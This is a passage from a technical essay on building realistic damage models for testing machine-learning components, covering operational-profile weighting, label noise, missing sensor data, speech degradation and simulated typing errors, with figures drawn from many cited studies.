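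This argument is weaker when a few conditions account for most of the danger. A pedestrian on a foggy road faces model A's 30% miss rate, however well the model performs in sunshine. People who walk to work at dawn in a foggy valley would bear much of the risk, but the average doesn't show this. The average also depends on a profile that may be wrong, while finding the highest error over a list of conditions doesn't require frequencies. By that measure, model B is better, with a highest error of 12% against A's 30%.

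The worst case depends heavily on which perturbations are included. Adding a sandstorm that makes both models fail completely would give them the same worst-case score, however much they differ in other conditions, and that score would be uninformative about roads where sandstorms never occur. Making a perturbation severe enough has the same effect. A worst-case test therefore still requires judging which conditions are plausible.

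A sensible requirement for a pedestrian detector combines an average with a ceiling for each condition inside the design domain. With a ceiling of 15%, model A fails the requirement because of fog, and its makers must either improve it or exclude fog from the design domain. A team that can reliably detect fog could also run B in fog and A otherwise, which would lower the average to 3.64%.

The harm from a miss can enter the weights too. Let h(s) be the expected harm from one miss in condition s. The score becomes

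Σ p(s) · h(s) · e(s)

In the opening example, B becomes the better choice if a miss in fog is more than 3.5 times as harmful as a miss elsewhere. That might be so if a human driver usually notices a pedestrian the detector misses on a clear day but seldom does in fog.

### An uncertain or changing profile

If the profile is uncertain, the engineer can calculate the scores over its plausible range. Suppose fog makes up between 1% and 5% of driving, and any increase in fog replaces clear weather. Model A scores better across this range, so more weather data wouldn't change the decision. If the range extends to 8%, the models' averages are as follows.

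| Share of fog | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.72% | 4.81% |
| 2% | 4.00% | 4.90% |
| 8% | 5.68% | 5.44% |

B now has the lower worst average, but only by 0.24 points, and if fog is rare, B's average is 1.09 points worse than A's. Given these figures, the engineer might reasonably choose A, unless the ceiling for fog rules A out. The scenario suite described above represents the same kind of uncertainty with an interval for each frequency, calculated from limited operational data and prior assumptions.

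Some driving will fall outside every condition on the list. Dividing the number of combinations seen exactly once by the number of drives gives a rough estimate of its share. If three combinations appeared once each in 1,000 independent drives, about 0.3% of future drives should include a new one. Assuming that the detector misses everyone on those drives adds about 0.3 percentage points to its average error.

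Profiles change when a fleet moves to another city, starts driving at night or enters a new season. If the engineer has kept the error for each condition, they can calculate the new average by changing only the weights. For example, moving to a town with 8% fog would change the choice from A to B. The engineer would not need further tests, provided that fog there has a similar range of densities and the detector performs in it as before. An engineer who kept only the old average would have to repeat the tests.

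*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats the old and new conditions of use as two probability distributions over driving scenarios. It combines evidence of failure-free operation in both with prior knowledge of how they differ, which can come from weather and lighting statistics, traffic counts, route records or expert judgement. For example, failure-free miles in a dry city shouldn't count in full as evidence of safety in a foggy one.

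After deployment, the vehicles can keep updating the profile. This needs no pedestrian labels, since a camera's exposure log shows how often it operates in the dark. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* recommends pairing such updates with a detector for sudden changes, because a long-run average responds slowly. After 1,000 hours with 2% fog, a winter month of 100 hours with 20% fog raises the running average only to 3.6%, well below the 6.7% at which B becomes the better model. CUBICS has a similar weakness because it never discounts old observations. A team could keep a separate profile for each season, or give recent months more weight, and recalculate the scores before the fog arrives.

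## Does randomly damaged training data resemble real faulty data?

Faults enter training data while people collect and label it. Annotators overlook pedestrians in dark images, two labelling firms follow different rules, and a sensor that breaks on Friday leaves a gap until Monday. Most experiments that deliberately damage a training set spread the damage evenly, but real faults cluster in particular classes, items, sources and periods. The same number of faults can have a very different effect when they are clustered than when they are spread evenly.

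### Even damage in PaTAS

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, tested a method for estimating how far to trust a neural network, given the quality of the data it learned from. One of their datasets contains 569 needle samples of breast masses, each described by 30 measurements such as radius, area and symmetry. The network has to tell benign masses from malignant ones. To damage the measurements, they gave each one a 30% chance of receiving noise:

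x' = x + μ, with μ drawn uniformly between −η and η

η is 30% of the largest value, and the software cuts off results that fall outside the valid range. Labels were damaged either by changing some at random or by replacing every label with another class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Damage to the training data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 97 |
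| Noisy measurements | 96 | 96 |
| Some labels changed | 69 | 94 |
| Noisy measurements and some labels changed | 66 | 85 |
| Every label replaced | 96–98 | 3–4 |

Training accuracy here measures agreement with the damaged labels, so at 69%, probably between a quarter and a third of those labels were wrong. The network still did well on the test data because most similar samples still had correct labels. Replacing every label in a two-class problem swaps the class names. The accuracy of 3–4% therefore means that the network learned to tell the classes apart almost perfectly but gave the opposite answers.

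Ouattara and colleagues also changed labels in the MNIST digits. Test accuracy was 97.9% with correct labels, 94.7% with 10% of them wrong, 93.7% with 30% and 82.8% with 50%. Such tolerance is less surprising than it looks. If half the labels of the digit 3 are wrong and the errors spread evenly over nine other digits, each wrong digit gets only 5.6% of the labels. With K classes and an error rate p, the correct label stays the most common one as long as

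1 − p > p / (K − 1), which is the same as p < (K − 1) / K

For ten classes the limit is 90%. For two classes it is 50%.

Randomly damaging training data can show how well a training process copes with errors that have no pattern. It also allows a fair comparison of two training methods, since both receive identical damage. Another use is testing software that detects bad labels. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) points out that the experimenter knows the type and place of every artificial error, which is rarely true of natural ones. For example, the trust score in PaTAS fell from 0.998 to 0.682 when 10% of the MNIST labels were wrong and stayed there at 30% and 50%, so it can detect wrong labels but not measure how many there are. The lowest error rate in that test was 10%, so the score's response to a dataset with 1% wrong labels is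 unknown.

Damage spread evenly across a dataset can't show how much the dataset's own faults reduce accuracy. In the breast data, for example, independent noise with a 30% chance of changing each value changes both radius and area in only 9% of samples, and the two values then usually contradict each other. Someone who traced the edge of a mass badly would get both wrong in a consistent way, so a network couldn't detect the error.

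### Random, class-dependent and item-dependent label errors

Let x be an item, such as an image, y its true class and ỹ its label in the dataset. Researchers sort label errors into three patterns according to what the probability of a wrong label depends on.

- Random errors, also called symmetric noise, give every item the same error rate p, and every wrong class the same probability, p / (K − 1).
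- Class-dependent errors follow a table of probabilities P(ỹ = j | y = i). Trucks may often become cars but never birds, and all trucks run the same risk.
- Item-dependent errors follow P(ỹ = j | y = i, x). A small truck in the dark runs a higher risk than a large one in sunshine.

Take 1,000 images in ten equal classes, with 100 wrong labels. The table shows three ways to place them.

| Where the 100 wrong labels are | Correct labels per class | What a classifier can learn from them |
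|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 90 in every class | All ten classes |
| Swapped between cars and trucks | 50 cars, 50 trucks, 100 in each other class | Eight classes, but not cars from trucks |
| On the ten night images of each class | 90 in every class | All ten classes by day, with no correct examples from night |

In the second row, the images labelled "car" consist of 50 cars and 50 trucks, and so do those labelled "truck". No training method can learn to tell cars from trucks from these labels, though it can still learn that both are vehicles. A classifier that guesses between the two and gets everything else right still reaches a respectable 90% accuracy.

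The night errors are harder to spot. If they are spread evenly across the other classes, the table of class errors looks the same as it would for random errors. An engineer who relied only on that table would simulate random damage and conclude that the dataset was good enough.

### How people mislabel images

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues built versions of two image sets in which they could set the share of wrong labels from 0 to 80%. The wrong labels were real labelling mistakes on web images, not random changes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues objected in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) that controlling the share of errors in this way may disturb their natural pattern. They paid online workers to label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers labelling each image, and published the labels as CIFAR-10N.

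Each worker's label was wrong about 17 to 18% of the time. Workers confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25 to 30% of cases, far more often than other pairs, and when they mislabeled an animal, they usually chose another animal. A majority vote of the three workers reduced the error rate to 9.0%.

The published figures suggest that these errors were not random. At least one worker was wrong on 40.2% of images, so all three were right on 59.8%. Independent errors at the same rates would leave all three right on only 55.8%. The three workers all agreed on 60.3% of images, so they chose the same wrong class on about 240. If the errors were random, there would be about three such images, and a majority vote would be wrong 6% of the time instead of 9%. An engineer who simulates random errors will therefore overestimate the benefit of hiring more annotators.

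Similarity between classes could explain part of this clustering, even if every truck were equally likely to be mislabelled. Wei and colleagues tested statistically whether errors also depend on the individual image and found that they do. They also found that models trained on human errors consistently performed differently from models trained on synthetic errors that depend only on the class.

### Newer comparisons of label errors

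Researchers still commonly add random errors to training data. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), for example, tests a training method on six datasets with artificial label errors, at rates from 12.5% to 75%, and on one with natural errors. Recent experiments give some idea of when random errors produce misleading results.

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created item-dependent label errors by degrading each CIFAR-10 image and classifying it with four networks. They picked one network at random and used its answer to label the clean image. They compared the result with PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which imperfect networks label undamaged images. They trained classifiers in the ordinary way and with two methods designed for bad labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled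 test images.

| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect networks (PL-IDN) | 19.4 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Snow on the images | 19.4 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Imperfect networks (PL-IDN) | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Gaussian noise on the images | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Low contrast in the images | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |

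With a fifth of the labels wrong, the source of the errors hardly mattered. With about half wrong, Co-Teaching was the best choice for randomly scattered errors but much worse than ordinary training for errors made by the labelling networks. Both special methods treat items that the network fits poorly as mislabelled, which works if errors are scattered. But Gaussian noise led the labelling networks to label many different things "frog", and only 24% of the images with that label showed one. Mistakes that follow a rule are easy to learn, so the methods kept many wrong labels and threw out correct ones.

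The rows for 19.4% are more relevant to most projects, because few teams would knowingly train on data with half its labels wrong. Both sources of error are also artificial. Islam and colleagues' labels were closer than PL-IDN's to the spread of answers people gave for CIFAR-10 test images, with a distance of 0.23 against 0.30 at the 19.4% error rate (0 means identical). However, those people saw undamaged pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how people would label noisy or snowy ones.

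*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten training methods on seven medical image datasets. Performance dropped substantially when error rates were high and when the labels contained real mistakes from clinical work. The clinical datasets contain different images and diseases from the datasets with artificial errors, so the pattern of errors is only one possible reason for any difference in results between the two groups.

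*LARP* (2025), however, found similar results with random and real label errors. It studies the cost of cleaning a dataset once for several learning methods. Its main experiments use random label errors, and a repeat used one worker's labels from CIFAR-10N. Random errors seem adequate for studying general trends, as *LARP* does, such as how the cost changes with the size of the dataset. The result gives less support for using them to predict a particular component's accuracy or which classes it will confuse.

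### Missing values and the sensor that fails when hot

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a value go missing, using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Let m be the pattern of gaps in a record x, and x_obs the part of the record that remains.

- Missing completely at random: P(m | x) = P(m). The gaps have nothing to do with the data.
- Missing at random: P(m | x) = P(m | x_obs). The gaps may depend on the data, but only on values that the record still contains.
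- Missing not at random: the gaps depend on the lost values themselves, even after taking the surviving ones into account.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since such gaps can be highly systematic. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) describes this case as more common and realistic than gaps that are completely random. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) calls it "self-masking" when a value causes its own loss, as when a temperature sensor fails because it is hot.

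Suppose a temperature sensor on a motor should deliver 1,000 readings, 800 at 60°C and 200 at 90°C, averaging 66°C, but 100 are missing. If a loose cable drops readings at random, about 80 cool and 20 hot ones are lost, and the average stays near 66°C. If heat stops the sensor, all 100 missing readings are hot ones, and the average of the rest falls to 63.3°C.

An engineer can repair this record if it also includes the motor's load and the motor is hot exactly when the load is heavy. The engineer can then see that every gap occurred under heavy load, so the values are missing at random, and filling the gaps with other heavy-load readings restores the average of 66°C. Without the load, the values are missing not at random. Filling the gaps with the average of the remaining readings leaves it at 63.3°C, and the engineer cannot detect the mistake from the data. A component that learns to recognise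 overheating from this record has also lost half its examples of overheating, whereas random deletion of 10% would have removed only a tenth of them.

### Experiments with different patterns of gaps

*One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) tests networks that fill in missing table entries, using 42 datasets and eleven artificial patterns of gaps. In nine of the patterns, values are missing not at random. For most patterns, the network trained on the matching pattern ranked first or second, but a network trained only on completely random gaps also did so on nine of the eleven. Random gaps are therefore a reasonable default when nobody knows why values are missing, at least for this task. The rankings don't show how large the remaining errors are, and the networks were tested on restoring values, not on making decisions from them.

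The three categories also don't describe how gaps are arranged. A hundred scattered gaps and one continuous block of a hundred both count as missing completely at random if chance alone decides where they fall. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) makes the related criticism that benchmarks usually delete each value independently with the same probability, although even truly random gaps in real data are unlikely to follow that pattern.

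*Uniform Inductive Spatio-Temporal Kriging* (2026) compares the effects of blocks of missing readings and scattered gaps on methods that estimate readings at places without a sensor. On one dataset, the blocks raised the average error of two methods by 26.9% and 29.3%. The same share of scattered gaps had little effect, presumably because the methods can fill a short gap well from neighbouring readings.

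The arrangement of missing values can also affect which method is chosen. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 64 datasets in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*. They trained three classifiers on complete data, picked the best one on validation data with gaps, and tested it on data with either the same arrangement of gaps or the other one. Picking on the wrong arrangement changed the choice in 35.5% of comparisons and lowered accuracy by 1.14 percentage points on average. The loss was negligible when 5% of values were missing and 2.46 points when 30% were.

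Most of this drop occurred when the classifier was chosen using blocks of missing readings and then applied to data with scattered gaps, which lost 1.84 points on average. Choosing it on scattered gaps and applying it to blocks had a small effect that was not statistically significant. For a sensor that mostly drops single readings, testing with blocks can therefore lead to a worse choice than testing with random deletion, even though blocks may look more like a real outage.

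### Values that are wrong but present

A broken sensor often keeps sending numbers. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) collected eight types of fault from engineering studies, including slow drift, weakened signals, spikes, distorted timing and a reading that sticks at its last value. They applied these faults to a forecasting model's inputs after training, but an engineer can also apply them to training data.

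The type of fault matters because software can recognise a blank reading and ignore it, while a temperature sensor stuck at 60°C all weekend makes a motor look healthy. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) replaces the readings of randomly chosen road sensors with zeros to represent lost connections. The study acknowledges that this leaves out constant and abnormally high readings. Windmann and colleagues set their severities to compare models, and they also say that a particular system needs validation against its own recorded faults.

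### Building a damage model from label checks

The most direct way to study label errors is to relabel part of the dataset. Suppose careful annotators relabel 1,000 randomly chosen items without seeing the old labels and find 100 errors. The estimated error rate is then 10%, give or take about 2 points. But with ten classes there are 90 possible kinds of confusion, so each has only about one example on average, too few to estimate each rate reliably. A sensible compromise is to estimate the few frequent confusions separately and spread the remaining errors evenly over the others. This fits CIFAR-10N, where mislabeled images from each class were mostly assigned to one or a few similar classes and the remaining errors were roughly random.

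A trained classifier can suggest which classes people are likely to confuse, although people and networks don't always make the same mistakes. The calculation needs some care. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) takes a classifier's confusion table C and changes class a into class b with probability

p · exp(C_ab) / Σ exp(C_ak), with the sum over all wrong classes k

Suppose the classifier calls 20% of cars trucks and never confuses them with anything else. If C contains fractions, only 13% of the mislabelled cars are labelled as trucks, barely more than the 11% expected if the wrong labels were spread evenly. If C contains counts, such as 20 cars out of 100, practically all of the mislabelled cars are labelled as trucks. C_ab / Σ C_ak avoids this problem because it gives the same result for fractions and counts.

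Ma and colleagues generate wrong labels image by image. They train a network on correctly labelled data, remove the true class from its predicted probabilities for each image, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The result, π(x), gives the probability of each wrong label for image x. With probability q, they replace the true label with one drawn from π(x). However, they draw q for each image from a bell curve around the chosen error rate, regardless of what the image shows. A blurred X-ray is therefore no more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one, and only the choice of wrong label depends on the image.

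The engineer can correct this by estimating q from the re-labelled sample, using properties such as size, brightness and distance. The difference could be large for a pedestrian detector. Suppose annotators overlook 2% of 900 pedestrians who are close or well lit, and 40% of 100 who are far away at night. They miss 58 people in total, or 5.8%. Deleting 5.8% of the boxes evenly would leave about 94 of the 100 distant people labelled, but the real dataset has labels for only 60. The detector is trained to treat the other 40 as background, so it learns that small, dark figures are part of the background.

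### Errors that share a source

Errors also cluster by source, because one annotator misunderstands a rule or one site has a dirty camera. Clustered errors can cause failures that random errors at the same rate would not. In PaTAS, Ouattara and colleagues added a small patch to a third of the MNIST training images and swapped the labels of the sixes and nines among them, so that about 7% of all labels were wrong. The trained network recognised 97.6% of ordinary sixes but only 1.0% of those with the patch. They designed this as an attack, but a time stamp that appears only on one careless team's images could have the same effect. A damage model should therefore assign errors to whole batches, annotators or cameras, in the proportions found in the re-labelled sample.

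Many teams now have people check labels proposed by a network, which adds another source of error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulates this by giving each item three kinds of difficulty: one that affects both people and machines, one that affects only people, and one that affects only machines. The shared difficulty makes people and machines wrong on the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than if they erred independently.

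### Using fault logs

Maintenance records can show how sensors fail in practice, much as re-labelling shows which errors annotators make. The PeMS archive of road-traffic data, for instance, includes daily sensor diagnoses that distinguish failed communication, missing samples, constant values and abnormally high values. An engineer can use such a log to copy a real outage, with its length and all the sensors it affected, onto a period with complete data. The two periods should have similar temperatures and loads. Otherwise, a fault caused by heat could be copied onto cool days, making it as unrelated to temperature as a randomly placed fault.

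Logs usually give the day when someone noticed a fault, so if a sensor drifted for three weeks before an inspection found the fault, its wrong readings from those weeks are marked as good. Comparing the old sensor with its replacement shows how far it had drifted, and a neighbouring sensor may show when the drift began.

Data from activity trackers, for example, can be missing for several reasons. In the records used in *LSM-2* (2025), gaps occur while a device charges, when a sleep mode turns off some sensors, and when software removes impossible values such as a heart rate of zero. Gaps are more common between midnight and six in the morning and often affect several signals at once. In eight sample records, between 27% and 63% of the data were missing, and no two had the same pattern of gaps.

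Without a log, the engineer has to assume a mixture. *T1* (2026) imitates sensor failures with a 5% chance of losing each reading and a 0.15% chance of losing a block of 24 to 96 time steps. If the 0.15% applies at every step, the blocks remove about 9% of the data, more than the single losses do, so it's worth checking the total after applying the damage. *MissMecha* (Zhou, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) offers free software that simulates all three of Rubin's types of missing data, for numbers and for categories such as colour, but the engineer still has to specify why the data are missing.

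### Faults already in the data

Artificial damage adds to the faults a dataset already has. If 3% of labels are wrong and the engineer changes a random 10%, about 12.7% end up wrong. To combine natural and artificial gaps, *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) marks present values as 1 and missing values as 0 in each pattern, then multiplies the two patterns, so a natural gap always remains a gap.

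Sometimes the natural faults are enough. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) obtains training data with real mistakes by moving items with human-confirmed label errors from the test set to the training set. An engineer who has re-labelled part of a dataset can also train the component twice on that part, once with the old labels and once with the corrected ones. The difference in test accuracy measures the effect of the real errors without any model of the damage. Artificial damage is then needed only to estimate what would happen if the labelling got worse, and the first check on it is whether it reproduces the measured drop in accuracy.

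## What does realistic degradation look like for speech, text and screen-operating agents?

A perturbation model for speech, text or web pages has to imitate human behaviour as well as physics. People speak differently in a noisy café than in a quiet room, whereas fog does not change the pedestrian behind it. People also notice and correct some of their typing errors, and web pages change because designers revise them.

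### Speech in a room

Most simulations of recorded speech use the equation

y(t) = Σ h(k) · v(t − k) + n(t)

where v is the clean voice, n the background noise and y the sound that the microphone records. The impulse response h describes the room. Its value h(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives with delay k, first straight from the talker's mouth and then as echoes from the walls. To measure it, an engineer plays a known sound where the talker would stand and records what reaches the microphone.

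Two quantities give the severity. The signal-to-noise ratio is

10 · log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

in decibels (dB), so at 0 dB voice and noise are equally powerful, and at −3 dB the noise is twice as powerful. The reverberation time is how long an echo takes to fade by 60 dB. If it is 0.4 seconds, a syllable has faded by 30 dB after 0.2 seconds and hardly disturbs the next one. If it is 1.6 seconds, the syllable has faded by only 7.5 dB, and 18% of its energy still overlaps with what follows.

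The CHiME challenges, a series of public competitions in recognising speech in noise, used this recipe early on. *Spectral feature mapping with mimic loss for robust speech recognition* (2018) describes how the second challenge took clean recordings of newspaper sentences, applied impulse responses from a family living room and added noise from the same room, at signal-to-noise ratios from −6 to 9 dB. The organisers reached each ratio by choosing a louder or quieter stretch of noise rather than adjusting the volume. This matters because loud noises in a living room usually have different causes (a vacuum cleaner, say) from quiet ones.

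The equation leaves out what happens after voice and noise mix. An overloaded microphone cuts off the peaks of the wave, and a phone line discards high frequencies. Software has to apply these effects to y, much as it adds camera noise after motion blur. The equation also keeps h fixed, although people turn their heads and walk about, and it treats v as independent of n, which is wrong whenever the talker can hear the noise.

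### The Lombard effect

People in noisy places automatically speak louder and at a higher pitch, and they draw out their vowels. Adding noise to speech recorded in a quiet studio doesn't reproduce these changes, which are known as the Lombard effect. Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, measured how much the effect matters for speech recognition. They used recordings of 54 people who each read 50 short sentences in quiet and 50 while hearing 80 dB noise through headphones. The headphones kept the noise out of the recordings, so the researchers could later add noise to the Lombard speech at any signal-to-noise ratio.

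The usual test, which trains and tests on ordinary speech with added noise, overestimated an audio-only recogniser's performance on Lombard speech at signal-to-noise ratios above −3 dB and underestimated it at lower ratios. Equalising the volume of the two kinds of speech didn't remove this pattern, so pitch and vowel length evidently matter too. Lip movements also change. A recogniser that used only side views of the mouth got 47.6% of the words in Lombard speech wrong after training on ordinary speech, and 39.5% after training on Lombard speech.

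All of this Lombard speech was recorded with 80 dB of noise, so even the tests with mild noise used voices raised for loud noise. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Mandarin Lombard Flavor Classification*, found four types of Lombard speech at noise levels between 30 and 80 dB, with boundaries that depend on the kind of noise. A realistic simulation would therefore have to match the talker's vocal effort to the noise. Collecting such speech isn't difficult. *Deep Speech* (2014), a paper on an early neural recogniser, describes playing loud noise through headphones while people recorded training sentences.

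### Simulated and real recordings in CHiME

The third CHiME challenge allowed a direct comparison of real and simulated noisy speech. Twelve people read newspaper sentences on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets, and a tablet with six microphones recorded them. The organisers paired these test recordings with simulated ones, made from clean speech and background noise. In *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) found that most methods performed consistently on both, except MVDR beamforming, which combines several microphones to keep the talker's voice unchanged while letting through as little other sound as possible.

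Beamforming depends on small differences between the signals that microphones receive, and a simulation can easily make those differences too regular. On the real tablet, the microphones' responses differed by up to 5 dB at some frequencies, and both tablet and talker moved. Vincent and colleagues note that an earlier study had found misleadingly good results for a related kind of beamformer on simulated data.

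*Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) matched simulation and reality more closely. Four people read sentences at various places in an apartment and then again in a studio, and the researchers measured an impulse response for each position. With one distant microphone, the weaker of two recognisers got 62.2% of words wrong on the real recordings and 64.7% on the simulated ones. The better recogniser, with the best microphone selected, got 28.0% and 29.2% wrong. Across six combinations of recogniser and microphone set-up, error rates were 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points higher on the simulated recordings, and the simulation ranked all six correctly. Few perturbations match reality this well, but the main disturbance was echo rather than noise, and the researchers had to take a measurement at every position.

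Simulated and measured results agreed less well in a competition to clean up speech for hearing aids. According to *Overview Of The 2023 Icassp Sp Clarity Challenge* (2023), five teams beat the baseline on simulated scenes. Four still beat it on measured scenes, but by a much smaller margin. The organisers suspected several causes, including that people speak differently to a distant microphone than to a close one in a studio.

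Background noise may be harder to simulate than room acoustics. In *RealMAN* (2024), one speech-cleaning network performed about as well when trained on simulated speech with real noise as on real speech with real noise, but simulated noise gave consistently worse results. The type of simulated noise also matters. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) found that Gaussian noise was a weak substitute for recordings from 12 environments. However, two speech models trained with noise from a more elaborate simulator performed about as well as they did with the recordings.

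### Seven recognisers in 2026

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, applied perturbations to real human speech and tested seven recognisers, including Whisper Large V3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The score is the word error rate,

(wrong words + omitted words + added words) / words spoken

which can exceed 100% if a recogniser adds many words. For Chinese and Japanese, the formula counts characters instead. The table shows the average over the seven recognisers, in per cent.

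| Perturbation | English, read aloud | English conversation | Chinese conversation | Japanese conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 19.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Echo | 9.5 | 31.9 | 25.7 | 45.3 |
| Distant microphone | 15.8 | 26.0 | 23.1 | 33.7 |
| Landline compression | 10.4 | 20.5 | 16.9 | 29.1 |
| Mobile compression | 5.2 | 22.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 52.0 |
| Bursts of noise between words | 6.7 | 87.6 | 24.9 | 138.7 |

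Tests on read English alone don't show which perturbations do the most harm in English conversation. In read English, landlines do more harm than mobile phones, and bursts of noise have little effect. In English conversation, mobile compression is slightly worse than landline compression, and bursts of noise are by far the worst perturbation. An error rate of 138.7% means that the recognisers output many words that nobody had said. The perturbations were the same in all four columns, so the differences come from the speech and the language.

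The severities aren't typical of everyday use. The simulated microphone is 4, 8 or 16 metres away, and few people talk to a phone from 16 metres. The clipping flattens the highest 40% of the signal's values, which is extreme. The bursts occur only between stretches of speech, but noise in a real room continues while people talk. These settings suit a diagnostic benchmark, which is what Tay and colleagues intended, but they don't suit predicting a particular product's error rate.

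Speech tests also need real voices. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on synthetic child speech and 21.7% on recordings of real children. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady sounds of children's speech.

Synthetic sound can also make a test too hard. *SCENEBench* (2026) asks audio models about everyday sounds. Their average accuracy in noticing background sounds was 13.6% on synthetic clips and 45.0% on real recordings, probably because the sounds overlapped less with speech in the recordings. But on explicit questions about where a noise was moving, accuracy fell from 36.2% on synthetic clips to 15.0% on real recordings, because real movement changes the loudness less than the simulated movement did. The models ranked in broadly the same order on both types of clip in the background-sound task, so the synthetic clips were more useful for comparing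 models than for predicting their accuracy.

### Records of real speech

Recordings from voice assistants and call centres would show which noises, distances and phone codecs occur together, and how people speak in those conditions. But recordings contain what people said, can identify them, and may include bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. A device could instead keep only measurements, such as the noise level, an estimate of the reverberation time and the share of clipped samples, which would show how often each kind of degradation occurs and how severe it is.

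Such measurements wouldn't show how people change their speech, so volunteers would still have to record sentences in real places, as they did for CHiME. Public recordings of some groups are scarce. Tay and colleagues tested children and older adults only in English and Chinese because they found too little good material in Japanese and Korean.

### Typing errors

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that researchers usually test language models on misspelt text by using rules to misspell some of the words in a standard dataset. The simplest rules change letters at random. People's typing errors have more structure because they depend on the keyboard layout. A typist who wants an "s" is more likely to hit the "a" beside it than the "p" at the other end.

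Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program called MulTypo that imitates these errors in 12 languages:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely to get an error as a 4-letter one.
2. It picks a letter in the word, never the first, and favours later positions.
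3. It replaces the letter with a neighbouring key, adds a neighbouring key, deletes the letter, or swaps it with the next one. It allows a swap only if the two letters belong to different hands. Additions make up about 15% of the errors and the other three about 28% each.

At least 15 people per language judged whether sentences containing errors looked natural. In English, they accepted on average 10.0 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors and 4.8 of 15 with random errors. MulTypo did significantly better than random errors in 11 languages, but not in Arabic.

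Zhao and colleagues then tested Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on text in four languages with errors from three sources. The real errors came from Wikipedia's edit history. The percentages in the column headings are errors per hundred words, and higher scores are better.

| Source of errors | Reading questions, 10% | Reading questions, 70% | Maths problems, 10% | Maths problems, 70% | Translation, 10% | Translation, 70% |
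|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 74.8 | 56.2 | 46.9 | 12.0 | 35.5 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia edits | 73.1 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 16.4 | 35.2 | 22.5 |
| MulTypo | 76.6 | 61.9 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 29.7 |

Over five tasks and three error rates, MulTypo's errors were the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' claim that the effect of MulTypo's errors generally lies between those of random changes and the Wikipedia edits, which they take as support for its realism. In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the score under random changes was closer to the score under the Wikipedia edits than the score under MulTypo was.

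Random changes aren't necessarily the better model, though. The Wikipedia data include edits that replace a word with one of different meaning, which can ruin a maths problem in a way that a typing slip seldom does. MulTypo is too mild in at least one respect, because it never alters numbers. Still, the comparison shows that errors can look natural to people and yet give a different score from real errors.

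The error rates in the table are also high compared with real typing. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) models a person who types, notices mistakes and goes back to fix them. When the simulated person typed carefully, 0.07% omissions and 0.11% wrong letters remained in the submitted text, close to the figures for people. If these are shares of letters, about 1% of five-letter words contain an error, which is a tenth of the lowest rate in the table. Hurried typists leave more errors, but hardly anyone sends a message with errors in 70% of the words.

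### Errors by language and device

At 10%, MulTypo's errors lowered the average score of the Gemma models by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, while the score in English rose by 2.0%. The languages weren't all tested on the same tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an English test would be a poor guide to how typos affect a service with Russian users.

MulTypo covers only physical keyboards. On a touchscreen, the error rate depends heavily on key size. If a thumb lands on average at the centre of a key, with a sideways standard deviation of 2 mm, it misses a 6 mm key to the left or right 13% of the time, but a 10 mm key only 1.2% of the time. Autocorrect then fixes many of these slips but turns others into correctly spelt wrong words. Chinese typists usually enter the sound of a word and choose from a list of characters, so their mistakes can also be valid characters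 with the wrong meaning. Changing random letters produces neither kind of error.

*KeySense* (2026), a system for typing with all ten fingers resting on a touchscreen, uses an error model, T, fitted to people's touches. For each letter, it learns how far and in which direction fingers land from the key, and it adds touches from the resting fingers. But it sets q(s) to make mild and severe errors about equally common, rather than as common as they are among people, so that its language model trains on a range of difficulties.

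### Records of real typing

Keystroke logs would provide realistic error rates for each device and language, but they also capture passwords and private messages. An app could instead store only counts, such as how often users typed "a", deleted it and typed "s". But these counts would leave out the errors that users missed, which are the ones a language model receives.

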